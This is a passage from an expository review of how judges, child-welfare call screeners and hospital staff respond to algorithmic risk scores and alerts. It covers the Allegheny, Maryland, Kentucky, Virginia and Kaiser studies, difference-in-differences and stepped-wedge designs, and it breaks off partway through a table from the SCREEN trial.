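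The later paper, however, counts only 41 mistaken flags. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval around 57% runs from about 42% to 72%, so the difference from 66% could easily be due to chance.

The later paper also compares the mistakenly flagged reports with similar reports that had no flag, and finds weak evidence that workers sometimes followed the mistaken flags. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the mistaken flag (*p* = 0.02, which misses the paper's own threshold of 0.01), and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Both findings can be true, because workers may have resisted mistaken flags more than correct ones and still have investigated some families only because a flag appeared. Forty-one cases are too few to show how often that happened.

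### Arithmetic errors in Maryland's sentencing worksheets

Judges in Maryland's circuit courts receive a recommended sentence that court staff or lawyers calculate on a worksheet from the facts of the case. The recommendation is advisory and involves no prediction about the defendant. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) looked for worksheets whose final recommendation did not match the facts recorded in the case, apparently because of a mistake.

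The mistaken recommendations affected sentences for violent and drug offences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too low and discount those that were too high. Bushway and colleagues found no such difference for drug and property offences, which are simpler and more common.

The asymmetry in violent cases fits two explanations. Judges may have noticed the errors and corrected only the harsh ones. Or they may have found the guidelines too severe, in which case they would also go below a correct recommendation, and might welcome a mistakenly low one without checking the sum. The asymmetry does show that a recommendation can have more influence when it is in the direction the judge already preferred.

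The design depends on the mistakes being accidental, but an apparent mistake can be deliberate. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, many of whom acknowledged changing a risk tool's inputs or outputs. One input to Virginia's tool, for example, is whether a defendant has a job of at least 20 hours a week. One officer told her that he didn't care whether the person was paying tax on the work. If officers change the inputs for defendants they consider safe, a researcher who later finds a score that doesn't match the file will mistake an officer's discretion for an error. The researcher will then conclude that judges followed the error, when officers and judges were both responding to the same defendant.

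Maryland's mistakes look more like real accidents. They were rarer for common types of offence and among people who completed more worksheets, as we would expect if practice prevents slips. A few may still have been deliberate.

An effect on sentences does not necessarily change how long people spend in prison. Bushway and colleagues find that the guidelines' net effect on time served was apparently small, because parole boards offset the influence the guidelines still had after the judge passed sentence.

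### Why call workers corrected more than judges did

Differences in method may explain part of the contrast. In Allegheny the fault affected riskier families, which would hide any tendency to follow a low score. In Maryland the mistakes seem unrelated to what the judges wanted, so it is easier to see how a wrong recommendation influenced them.

The people were also in different positions. When the tool read a family's history as zero, the call worker could still look up the correct history in the county's data system. The workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the tool gave them a score with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that all of this may have helped, although an explanation that listed the tool's inputs might have either exposed the zeros or persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the records.

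A sentencing recommendation is harder to check against the facts than a risk score. A worker who sees a score of 5 beside a thick file can tell that something is missing. But no fact about a robbery shows that the right sentence is six years rather than four, because the guidelines supply the standard. A judge who suspected a mistake would have to redo the worksheet to check. This may also be why the one hint of deference in Allegheny concerns the flag, which is an instruction to workers, rather than the score.

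Workers' experience could also matter. At a child abuse hotline studied in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. If the same is true in Allegheny, a similar fault might do more damage today than the one in 2016 did, because more of the staff have never worked without a score.

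None of this shows that workers can improve on a score when the software is working properly. The zeros created a visible mismatch between the score and the file. Most of a model's errors produce no such mismatch, because the inputs are all correct and the family turns out differently from similar families. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study faced this kind of error, and most of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

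### The dispute over racial disparities

Researchers disagree about whether the workers or the tool made decisions in Allegheny fairer. Fogliato and colleagues calculated the share of reports that workers screened in before and after the tool's launch. They also calculated the share the tool would have screened in if the county had investigated only the reports with the highest displayed scores, keeping the number of investigations the same.

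| | Reports involving a Black child | Other reports | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| Tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 |

Human discretion therefore made the gap 6 points smaller than it would have been under the tool alone. Workers narrowed the gap by using information besides the score. They were no more willing to depart from the score for one group than for the other.

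In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) also credit the workers with reducing the tool's disparities. In a blog post about the research, GroupLens (2022), a university research group, describes a worker who searched a family's criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse and said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what’s going on today". If Black parents are more likely to have old records of that kind, ignoring those records would narrow the racial gap whether or not the worker was thinking about race.

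Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compare workers' decisions with the tool to workers' decisions before it, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Their difference-in-differences estimate is the change in the screen-in rate for reports involving Black children minus the change for reports involving White children. The gap between the two rates was 10.9 percentage points before the tool and shrank by 3.3 points. Among the highest-scoring reports, it shrank by 6.0 points, from about 9. Two of the three researchers disclose in the paper that they built the tool under contract and still work with the county.

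The objection is fair as a point about policy, but it doesn't contradict the earlier finding. Workers using the tool can produce a smaller gap than either the workers or the tool would alone.

The studies do conflict on the effect of introducing the tool. Fogliato and colleagues found no significant change in disparities, but their data cover three years, compared with nearly ten in the later study. Their estimate for reports that deserved a flag points in the same direction as the later one but is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The larger study is therefore the better guide. It still assumes that nothing else changed the gap at about the same time, and its yearly estimates suggest that the overall gap narrowed sharply in 2016 and then partly widened again. The reduction among the highest-scoring reports lasted.

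The gap could narrow without fewer investigations of Black families. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted screened-out reports that were followed by a child's removal from home within six months. These fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports involving White children, and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children. The larger relative fall for White children suggests that the tool led workers to screen in high-risk White families they used to miss.

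Rittenhouse and colleagues give much of the credit to the rule that sends the highest scores to investigation unless a supervisor agrees otherwise, but the accidental errors complicate that explanation. In the tool's first 17 months, the flag was often missing from reports that should have had it, and workers screened in those reports at about the same rate as reports that had it. Most still had fairly high displayed scores, so the scores alone may have persuaded workers. But if the missing flags belonged to riskier families, as the other results suggest, the rule could have mattered more than this comparison implies.

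## Court rollouts and why total outcomes often stay the same

When a state adopts a risk tool, judges usually start receiving scores in every eligible case from the same date. A before-and-after comparison therefore also picks up the effects of anything else that changed, such as crime, policing or prison space. To separate these effects, researchers look for cases that the tool didn't cover but that went through the same courts in the same years.

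In Virginia, for example, the share of eligible defendants whom judges sent to jail or prison rose from 81% to 82% after the state introduced a risk tool for sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) give these figures in a policy brief for the American Constitution Society, a legal organisation. If incarceration among ineligible defendants had risen by 3 percentage points over the same period, that would suggest the courts were becoming harsher in general and the tool had held back part of the rise. Its effect would then be 1 − 3 = −2 points. Researchers call this calculation difference-in-differences:

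effect = (*E*after − *E*before) − (*N*after − *N*before)

where *E* is the average outcome among eligible defendants and *N* is the average among ineligible ones.

The estimate is right only if the two averages would have changed by the same amount without the tool. This is the parallel-trends assumption. One group can have a higher incarceration rate throughout, as long as the gap would have stayed constant without the tool. Researchers can check whether the groups' rates moved together in earlier years, but that doesn't prove they would have continued to.

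The tool must also have no effect on the comparison group, which is doubtful when the same judges sentence both groups. If judges apply what they learn from the scores to ineligible defendants, the subtraction removes part of the tool's effect. The same interference was a concern in the Dane County trial.

### When places adopt a tool at different times

Many reforms spread from one county to the next. Researchers often analyse them with a single regression that gives each county its own baseline and each year its own average, then estimates one effect of having the tool. The problem is that this regression partly compares counties that adopt the tool later with counties that already have it.

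Suppose county A adopts a tool in 2020 and county B in 2021. In each county, the tool raises the release rate by 10 points in its first year and by only 4 points in its second, because judges lose interest. Between 2020 and 2021, B's release rate rises by 10 points and A's falls by 6. Using A as the comparison for B gives

10 − (4 − 10) = 16 points,

which is more than the tool ever achieved anywhere. If the effect instead grew from 4 points to 10, the same comparison would give 4 − (10 − 4) = −2, and a tool that raised releases in both counties would appear to reduce them.

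The full regression averages these biased comparisons with sound ones, so the overall bias is usually smaller. Researchers can avoid the bias by comparing each adopter only with places that don't yet have the tool, and by estimating the effect separately for each year since adoption. Judges' responses to a tool often fade, and when they do, the biased comparisons make the tool look better than it is. In Travis County, Texas, the responses lasted no more than two months.

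Kentucky and Virginia each changed the rules for nearly the whole state on one date, which avoids this problem. But researchers then can't compare courts under the new rules with similar courts in the same state that are still under the old ones.

### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky's courts had used some kind of pretrial algorithm inconsistently since the 1970s. In February 2011, after a decade of growth in its jail and prison population, the state passed a law that made the risk assessment mandatory from June. The law also made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, though judges could override the default.

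The law was an early chance to study these tools in practice. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson wrote in 2018 that there was "virtually no evidence" on how their use affected incarceration, crime or racial disparities. Her study of Kentucky found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, as The Intercept (2020) reported. The rise was larger among defendants with low or moderate scores.

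Among defendants with low or moderate scores, the share released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, according to Stevenson and Doleac. If judges had followed every recommendation, the share would have risen by 37 percentage points, to 100%, so the law achieved about a ninth of the possible increase.

The difference between 13 points and 4 points is probably due to defendants who would have paid bail. On these figures, at least two thirds of the low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail because of the law would have been released anyway.

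By the start of 2016, more than half of the rise in release without money bail had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". The total release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants fell further, and within a couple of years it was below its level before the reform.

That last fact doesn't mean the law had become useless or harmful. If judges had simply stopped paying attention to it, the release rate should have returned to about 63%. A lower rate suggests that something else was also keeping people in jail, and the law may still have been getting some of them out. A before-and-after comparison can't show how many. (Albright's study, which a later section covers, isolates the effect of the recommendation.)

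Judges also varied widely in how often they followed the default of release without money bail. The median judge granted such release to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, while some granted it to more than 70% and others almost never did. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reports that nearly 60% of the state's cases involve money bail and argues that where people live determines whether they stay in jail.

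Local differences in how judges respond to a reform can change racial disparities across a state even if no judge treats anyone differently because of race. Suppose county A has 900 White and 100 Black defendants, and county B has 500 of each. After a reform, judges in A release an extra 10% of defendants from each group, while judges in B ignore it. Statewide, 90 more of the 1,400 White defendants are released (6.4%), but only 10 more of the 600 Black defendants (1.7%). The racial gap in release rates widens by almost 5 percentage points. Something like this seems to have happened in Kentucky, where racial disparities grew after its reform largely because some regions responded more than others.

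### Virginia's sentencing tool

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds for them, the state set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and asked a new sentencing commission to find a way to select those who posed the least risk. After a pilot in six judicial circuits, the commission launched its risk score statewide on 1 July 2002.

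The score applies to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and whom the state's sentencing guidelines would otherwise send to jail or prison. It predicts whether a person will be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the 9 added for five or more previous spells in jail or prison.

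If the total is below a cut-off, the officer ticks a box on the cover sheet to recommend diversion. For a defendant facing prison (a sentence of more than a year), diversion means probation or a shorter term in jail. For one facing jail, it means probation or another community sentence. Judges have to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but diversion counts as within them when the box is ticked.

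Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, conclude that judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool, but that it did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. Most of the detail below comes from their 2019 working paper of the same title, with later figures from the online appendix to the published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023).

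The label clearly influenced sentences. People just above the cut-off, who didn't get a diversion recommendation, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than people just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Scores showed no obvious bunching on either side of the cut-off, and defendants' characteristics didn't jump there. (Bunching is hard to rule out because the scoring system makes multiples of three unusually common.)

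Judges granted diversion to only 44% of the defendants recommended for it, and to 16% of those whose scores were too high for a recommendation. Among recommended defendants, the rate ranged from about 20% for the strictest judges to nearly 70% for the most lenient. *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review, also found that use of the tool varied greatly and that judges were divided about it. In a statewide survey cited in the working paper, half of judges said they always or almost always considered the tool's results, while 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience.

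The sentencing decisions attributed to judges here are partly made by prosecutors and defendants, because nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas. Prosecutors can see the score while negotiating, and the judge often approves a sentence the two sides have already agreed on.

### The effect on totals

Stevenson and Doleac measured the net effect by comparing changes in sentences and reoffending among eligible defendants with changes among ineligible ones. They left out the pilot circuits, which already had an earlier tool. The estimate covers everyone who appeared eligible, although only about 70% of them had a score on file, partly because staff sometimes skipped the assessment.

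Comparing eligible with ineligible defendants helped separate the tool's effect from a change in defendants' ages. Among eligible defendants, the share under 23 fell by 1.6 percentage points after the tool was introduced, more than chance would usually produce. Judges treat young defendants differently, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed this change with the effect of the tool. The share fell by almost exactly the same amount among ineligible defendants. Sentences and reoffending in the two groups also showed no sign of diverging in the years before the reform.

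The table compares the working paper with the later appendix.

| Estimate | 2019 working paper | 2023 appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length just above the cut-off, compared with just below | about 23% longer (*p* < 0.01) | about 23.5% longer (*p* ≈ 0.03) |
| Net effect on incarceration | small, not significant | +1.0 point (standard error 0.8) |
| Net effect on sentence length | small, not significant | about +4% (standard error 2.3) |
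| Net effect on new felony convictions within three years of sentencing | about +1 point, significant | +0.8 points (standard error 0.5) |
| Change in incarceration of under-23s relative to older defendants | +4 points | +4 to +5 points, depending on the years included |
| The same change if judges had followed every recommendation | +15 points | +8 to +16 points, depending on how the rule works |

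The main conclusions held, but some details changed. The working paper described the net effect on sentences as a precisely estimated zero. The estimates in the appendix are consistent with a modest increase, and when Stevenson and Doleac compare eligible defendants only with other people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences, sentences rise by about 6%, a statistically significant increase.

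The evidence that reoffending fell became weaker. The working paper had found weak signs of fewer new felony charges over five to seven years, but in the appendix those estimates are slightly positive. Felony convictions within three years of release, rather than sentencing, rose by 1.6 points (standard error 0.6). With so many measures of reoffending, one significant result isn't strong evidence that the tool increased crime, but none of the estimates suggests a meaningful reduction.

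Introducing the tool barely changed the incarceration rate. The effect of human discretion could be much larger, but it depends on what "following the algorithm" would have meant, which is unclear even in a state with written rules. In the appendix's simulations, incarceration would have fallen by about 19 points if every defendant recommended for diversion had avoided jail and prison, but by only about 7 points if those of them facing prison had instead received 12 months in jail. A third simulation also gives defendants above the cut-off the average sentence for people with similar scores and recommended sentences, and incarceration rises by nearly 5 points. This is probably because an average sentence is almost never zero, so nobody above the cut-off gets the probation that judges sometimes grant.

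### Leniency for some and severity for others

Virginia designed the tool only to reduce sentences. It recommends diversion for defendants who get a tick and makes no new recommendation for the rest. Total incarceration could still stay the same if judges took a missing tick as a warning and sentenced those defendants more harshly.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 defendants get a recommendation and 600 don't. Let *a* be the change in the incarceration rate of the first group, and *b* the change for the second, both in percentage points. If the 6-point jump at the cut-off applies to everyone, then

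*b* − *a* = 6

and if total incarceration doesn't change,

0.4*a* + 0.6*b* = 0.

The solution is *a* = −3.6 and *b* = +2.4. Among the 400, judges keep about 14 people out of jail or prison who would otherwise have gone, and among the 600, they send about 14 who would otherwise have stayed out.

If the recommendation had helped the 400 without hurting anyone else, *a* would be −6 and *b* would be 0. Total incarceration would fall by 2.4 points, or about 1.7 points if only 70% of defendants have a score. The 95% confidence interval in the appendix runs from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 2.7, which excludes both figures. A clear jump and an unchanged total therefore suggest that harsher decisions for other defendants offset the leniency toward the 400. This inference isn't certain, because the size of the jump is uncertain and the effect may be smaller for defendants far from the cut-off.

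Stevenson and Doleac also looked for the offset directly. They didn't have scores for people sentenced before July 2002, so they reconstructed approximate ones from age, gender, offence and criminal record. After the tool was introduced, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. In the appendix, they confirm that sentences became more strongly linked to predicted risk.

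Something similar happened in reverse with Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders, introduced in 2001. High scores raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence and low scores left the recommendation unchanged, so the tool should only have made sentences longer. People just above its first cut-off did get sentences about 34% longer than those just below. Yet across all defendants convicted of rape, the incarceration rate fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter, according to the working paper.

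Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protects judges politically. A judge who is lenient with a sex offender risks a public outcry if he offends again, but the decision is easier to defend if he had been officially rated low risk. Several judges told them this. The explanation is plausible, but it needs testing elsewhere because sex offenders made up only 3% of cases and the result comes from one reform.

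Decisions that offset each other are easy to miss in a total, as in the mid-Atlantic bail study. But offsetting doesn't explain why reoffending stayed the same in Virginia, because judges there gave longer sentences to riskier people and shorter ones to less risky people, which should have prevented some crime.

### Mercy for the young

Reoffending did not fall, and Stevenson and Doleac's preferred explanation is that judges have aims besides preventing it. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, on the grounds that young people are less responsible for their actions and may grow out of crime. But youth is also one of the best predictors of reoffending, so it raises a defendant's risk score. A judge who is lenient with a high-scoring 20-year-old may therefore be giving weight to the defendant's youth.

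About 27% of eligible defendants in Virginia were under 23. After the tool arrived, their chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimated this by calculating a difference-in-differences for each age group and subtracting one from the other. In the working paper's main simulation, the relative rise would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Simulations in the appendix range from 8 to 16 points, so it is uncertain how much judges helped young defendants by departing from the recommendations, but the actual rise was smaller than in every version.

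They did so mainly by overriding the tool. Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, those under 23 were 6 or 7 percentage points more likely to get diversion. Women and unemployed people also received more lenient treatment than others with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac's own risk estimate didn't predict the overrides, so judges don't seem to have relied on better information about risk.

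Some of this leniency may be a response to criminal records rather than age. If a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old have the same score, the younger man got 13 of his points for his age, so he must have fewer points than the older man for other things, such as earlier convictions. A judge who cared only about criminal records would treat him more leniently. Stevenson and Doleac allow for this by comparing people with the same recommended sentence, which also reflects their records, but that adjustment may not capture everything a judge sees in a file.

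Leniency towards the young also does not prove that judges understood the risk. A judge who wrongly believes that young offenders are unlikely to return would make the same decisions as one who knows the risk and accepts it. Stevenson and Doleac think such a mistaken belief is unlikely, given the long tradition of leniency, and suggest that earlier research may have exaggerated judges' prediction errors by overlooking aims such as leniency towards the young. Their warning applies less clearly to the mid-Atlantic bail study, because the law there required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

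Judges were not equally lenient with all defendants. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, according to the appendix. The tool had no clear effect on racial disparities across the state, although the working paper can't rule out a relative increase of 12% in Black defendants' sentences. Among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the tool, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to White defendants'.

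That last result deserves caution because Stevenson and Doleac identified the responsive judges by estimating each judge's jump at the cut-off separately. Many judges had few cases near the cut-off, so some will have landed in the wrong half by chance.

### Fading use and weak prediction

Judges in both states seem to have used the tools less over time, which explains much of what happened in Kentucky. But the decline in use can't explain why Virginia's totals stayed the same from the beginning. When Stevenson and Doleac analysed only the year before and the year after the launch, incarceration still didn't fall. They estimated a rise of 0.9 points, almost the same as the 1.0 points over the main four-year period.

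Weak prediction better explains why reoffending didn't fall. Virginia's score has an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than chance, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for the pretrial tools mentioned earlier. Virginia can't easily fix this with a better algorithm. Stevenson and Doleac trained a more flexible model on more information, including race and exact age, and its AUC was only 0.59. They note that everyone in this sample was convicted of a fairly similar nonviolent offence, which makes reoffenders harder to identify than in a more varied group.

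Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that prison wiped out the tool's benefits by causing as much crime after release as it prevented while people were locked up. They compared people just above and below the cut-off and found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. This evidence comes only from borderline defendants.

### An effect too small to detect

The expected fall in reoffending was probably tiny, as the earlier example of 1,000 defendants shows. The tool sends about 14 higher-risk people to jail or prison and keeps about 14 lower-risk people out. Suppose that 22% of the higher-risk group and 12% of the lower-risk group would reoffend if free. These rates are invented, but they imply an AUC of about 0.58, like the real score. Even if incarceration prevented every new offence during the three years, the number of reoffenders would fall by only

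14 × (0.22 − 0.12) = 1.4 per 1,000 defendants,

or 0.14 percentage points. Changes in the length of sentences might add about as much again.

The appendix estimates the effect on reoffending with a standard error of about 0.5 points. A study with that precision could reliably detect only changes of about 1.5 points or more, roughly ten times the expected change of 0.14 points. Detecting the expected change would take about 100 times as many cases, or six million felony defendants, which is more than Virginia has.

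The data do rule out a large benefit. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.3 percentage points to a rise of 1.9, from a starting rate of somewhat under 20%. Simulations had led people to expect much more. The bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. That estimate assumed the algorithm would make the decisions, but in Virginia judges made them, and the tool changed the outcome for perhaps 3 people in 100.

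Offsetting decisions therefore best explain the unchanged incarceration rate. Judges' small response to the risk score and the score's weak predictive power are enough to explain why no fall in reoffending appeared. Leniency toward young defendants probably reduced the benefit further, but the totals would look much the same without it.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing data are scores from before the launch. If officials had calculated the score for a year without showing it to anyone, researchers could compare sentences at each score with and without the tool, and see directly whether judges became more lenient below the cut-off, harsher above it, or both. This wasn't possible in Virginia because the records lacked some of the facts needed to score earlier defendants. A state introducing a tool today could easily collect those facts.

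Telling mercy from error requires knowing what judges believe. A court could ask judges, at least in a sample of cases, to estimate the defendant's chance of reoffending before passing sentence. If judges accurately predicted young defendants' risk and were still lenient, they would be pursuing another aim. If they underestimated the risk, better information might change their decisions.

To detect fading use, researchers could estimate the jump at the cut-off separately for each year. A shrinking jump would show that judges were paying less attention to the label, even if total incarceration stayed constant. These yearly estimates would be less useful for studying Kentucky's fall below its original release rate, which would require a comparison with defendants whom the law didn't affect.

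Larger samples alone would help answer few of these questions. Several states could pool their data to look for small effects on reoffending, but a tiny average effect could still mean that judges ignored the score or that they followed a poor one.

### New Jersey and the question of what moved the total

Totals don't always stay the same. New Jersey's jail population "plummeted" after the state introduced a risk assessment, according to Stevenson and Doleac's 2018 brief. But the assessment was part of a comprehensive bail reform, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the score succeeded where Kentucky's and Virginia's had failed.

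But New Jersey's law, which took effect in 2017, not only gave judges a risk score but also made money bail rare and let them detain dangerous defendants outright after a hearing. Under Kentucky's law, a judge who distrusted a low score could still set bail at $1,000. New Jersey judges could rarely do that, so a defendant who would once have stayed in jail because he couldn't pay a few hundred dollars would usually go home even if the judge never looked at his score.

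Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges' political incentives may also matter. New Jersey's governor appoints its judges, and the governors at the time supported the reform. Kentucky's judges face elections, while Virginia's need the legislature to reappoint them, so judges in both states may fear looking soft on crime. But the three states differ in their laws, courts and politics, so comparing them can't show which difference was responsible.

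To isolate the score's effect, a researcher would need courts that had the new law but not the tool, or judges under the new law who saw the score only in randomly chosen cases. Utah's trial of the Public Safety Assessment comes closest to the second design, and showing the score there reduced the use of cash bail by about 5 points. Neither design would capture the score's possible effect on legislators, who might not have agreed to restrict money bail without a tool to reassure them. If so, the score could have helped reduce jail populations even if it didn't influence judges' decisions.

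Reviews of the field have to combine all these reforms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This fits the totals in Kentucky and Virginia, but it fits individual cases less well in Virginia, where sentences rose by a tenth for one group of defendants and fell for another. A review that averages totals will record those opposite changes as no effect. It may also attribute New Jersey's empty jail cells to the risk score, unless it separates reforms that only gave judges information from those that also limited what judges could do with it.

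## Staggered rollouts of alerts in hospitals

A hospital alert, like a court's risk score, helps only if the people who receive it do something differently. The software has to issue the alert while there is still time to act. A nurse or doctor then has to see it, believe it, and give a treatment they would otherwise have given later or not at all, and that treatment has to work.

Some patients drop out at every step. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients on a ward are going to deteriorate. The alert fires for 25 of them, and staff read it for 20 and believe it for 15. They change the treatment of 9, because the other 6 were already getting the right care, and the new treatment saves 3. The number saved is

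50 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.33 ≈ 3.

A perfect model that caught all 50 would save only 6 if staff reacted in the same way.

### Where alerts fail

In *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review of prediction tools in hospitals, Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026) report that real alerts have failed at several of these steps. One widely used sepsis model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients but caught only 7% of the sepsis cases that staff were undertreating. Staff therefore rarely learned anything from it that could have changed a patient's care.

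An alert based on a standard early-warning score fired 175,357 times in a year at two Duke University hospitals, and nurses ignored 86% of the alerts. The rate of death or transfer to intensive care was 6% lower than before at one hospital and 10% lower at the other, but both confidence intervals include no change. Duke staff also used a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge, but they had the resources to help only about a quarter of the patients it flagged.

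Researchers can test the first step on its own by running a model live without showing anyone its alerts. *P-WIN deployment* describes such a test in a children's intensive care unit. The model detected 8 of 10 cardiac arrests and almost twice as many deteriorations as the unit's existing warning tool, but only about 4% of its alerts were correct. Because doctors didn't see the alerts, the test couldn't show whether they would have trusted a model that was wrong so often.

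### Silent alerts as a comparison group

To test the whole chain, researchers need to compare patients whose alerts staff could see with similar patients whose alerts staff couldn't see. A staggered rollout provides both groups. In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the alerts and switches them on at a randomly assigned date, until all wards have them.

The dates matter because patients with alerts tend to arrive later than patients without them. Suppose that, without alerts, a spreading infection would raise mortality from 10% to 12% to 14% in successive months, and that an alert lowers mortality by 2 percentage points wherever it is on.

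| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 10% (off) | 10% (on) | 12% (on) |
| Ward B | 10% (off) | 12% (off) | 12% (on) |

Average mortality is 11.3% with the alert on and 10.7% with it off, so the alert seems to kill people. Comparing the two wards in month 2 gives the right answer, a reduction of 2 points. Researchers therefore adjust for the date as well as for each ward's usual mortality. (This does not remove the separate bias that can arise when an effect grows or fades after adoption.)

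Most patients never trigger an alert, so an effect on those who do is hard to see in a ward's overall mortality. The hospital can solve this by running the software on every ward from the start and hiding its alerts until the ward's turn comes. Let *A* = 1 if a patient's data cross the alert threshold, let *V* = 1 if staff can see alerts, and let *Y* be the outcome. Then

effect on flagged patients = E[*Y* | *A* = 1, *V* = 1] − E[*Y* | *A* = 1, *V* = 0].

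The same rule picks the patients on both sides of the subtraction.

The calculation assumes that visible alerts don't affect who gets flagged. If staff who work with alerts start measuring blood pressure more often, the software will find more abnormal readings and flag patients who are less ill. Mortality among flagged patients would then fall even if nobody received better care. Counting from each patient's first alert helps, because staff haven't yet responded to a warning about that patient, but it doesn't remove the effect of a change in routine care.

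### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study with a positive result. It evaluated the Advance Alert Monitor at Kaiser Permanente, a health system in Northern California. Every hour, this model estimates a ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within the next 12 hours, and it issues an alert when the risk reaches 8%. At that threshold, it catches 49% of deteriorations and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

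Ward staff don't see the alerts, because Kaiser wanted to avoid alert fatigue. Specially trained nurses monitor the alerts remotely and read the patient's record. They contact a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the physician. The physician can start a rescue plan, request an urgent palliative-care consultation, or both. The remote nurses check that the team follows through. At hospitals with the system, rapid-response nurses worked around the clock and had no regular patients of their own.

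Nineteen Kaiser hospitals switched on the alert system between August 2016 and January 2019. Kaiser randomised the order of only the first three, which were expected to have the most deaths and other poor outcomes. It chose the order of the other 16 for operational and geographic convenience. Escobar and colleagues later used electronic records to calculate when patients at the waiting hospitals would have triggered an alert, because the system had not run there, even silently, before launch.

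They compared 15,487 hospital stays in which staff could respond to an alert with 28,462 in which the system would have issued one. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjusting for illness, hospital and date, Escobar and colleagues estimated a relative risk of death of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), or 3.8 percentage points fewer deaths. Only 8% of eligible stays involved an alert, so this amounts to 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible stays. (The paper also gives a total of 520 deaths avoided a year, but 3.0 per 1,000 applied to its 153,000 yearly stays is about 460.)

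Hospitals often improve for reasons unrelated to any alert, and because the launch dates were mostly not random, such improvements could have affected the result. Patients who never reached the threshold provide a check. If the hospitals had become better at everything, these patients should have benefited too, but their adjusted risk of death hardly changed (relative risk 0.97, interval 0.93 to 1.02). However, this check would miss an improvement that helped only the sickest patients. Kaiser's programme also ensured that rapid-response nurses were available around the clock, which could have produced such an improvement without any algorithm.

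The launch dates also limit how far the result applies, because the first six hospitals supplied 76% of the stays with a live alert and the last had the system for only six weeks of the study. The analysis counts patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. If follow-up ended with the study in February 2019, some deaths after alerts in the final month would be missing, all of them from live-alert stays, since every hospital had the system by then. That month probably accounts for only about 1 in 15 live-alert stays, so the error could explain at most a small part of the benefit.

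It's more troubling that Escobar and colleagues couldn't find a change in treatment that explained the lower mortality. They found no clinically significant differences in vital-sign checks, therapies or decisions about resuscitation. Flagged patients were less likely to die without a palliative-care referral, but that doesn't explain why fewer died. Staff may have acted earlier, or more appropriately, in ways that these measures didn't capture. The researchers couldn't establish when clinicians acted after an alert or exactly what they did, and acknowledge that a broader change in hospital culture could be responsible.

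### SCREEN's visible and masked alerts

The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia randomised the whole rollout and ran its alerts silently before switching them on. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes how 45 wards in five hospitals were assigned to nine sequences of five, with one sequence due to switch on every two months. Arabi and colleagues published the results in 2025. According to a summary by Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises medical trials, the analysis covered 60,055 patients on 43 wards between October 2019 and July 2021.

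The alert used a simple clinical rule, not machine learning. It fired when a patient's record showed at least two of three danger signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. SCREEN therefore provides evidence about the effect of showing staff an alert, but little about whether a more sophisticated prediction would help.

The table shows the steps of the alert process in order. The acknowledgement and treatment figures cover only patients who triggered an alert, and none of the figures are adjusted for differences between the groups.

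| | Alerts masked | Alerts visible |
|---|---|---|
| Patient triggered an alert | 17.6% | 14.6% |
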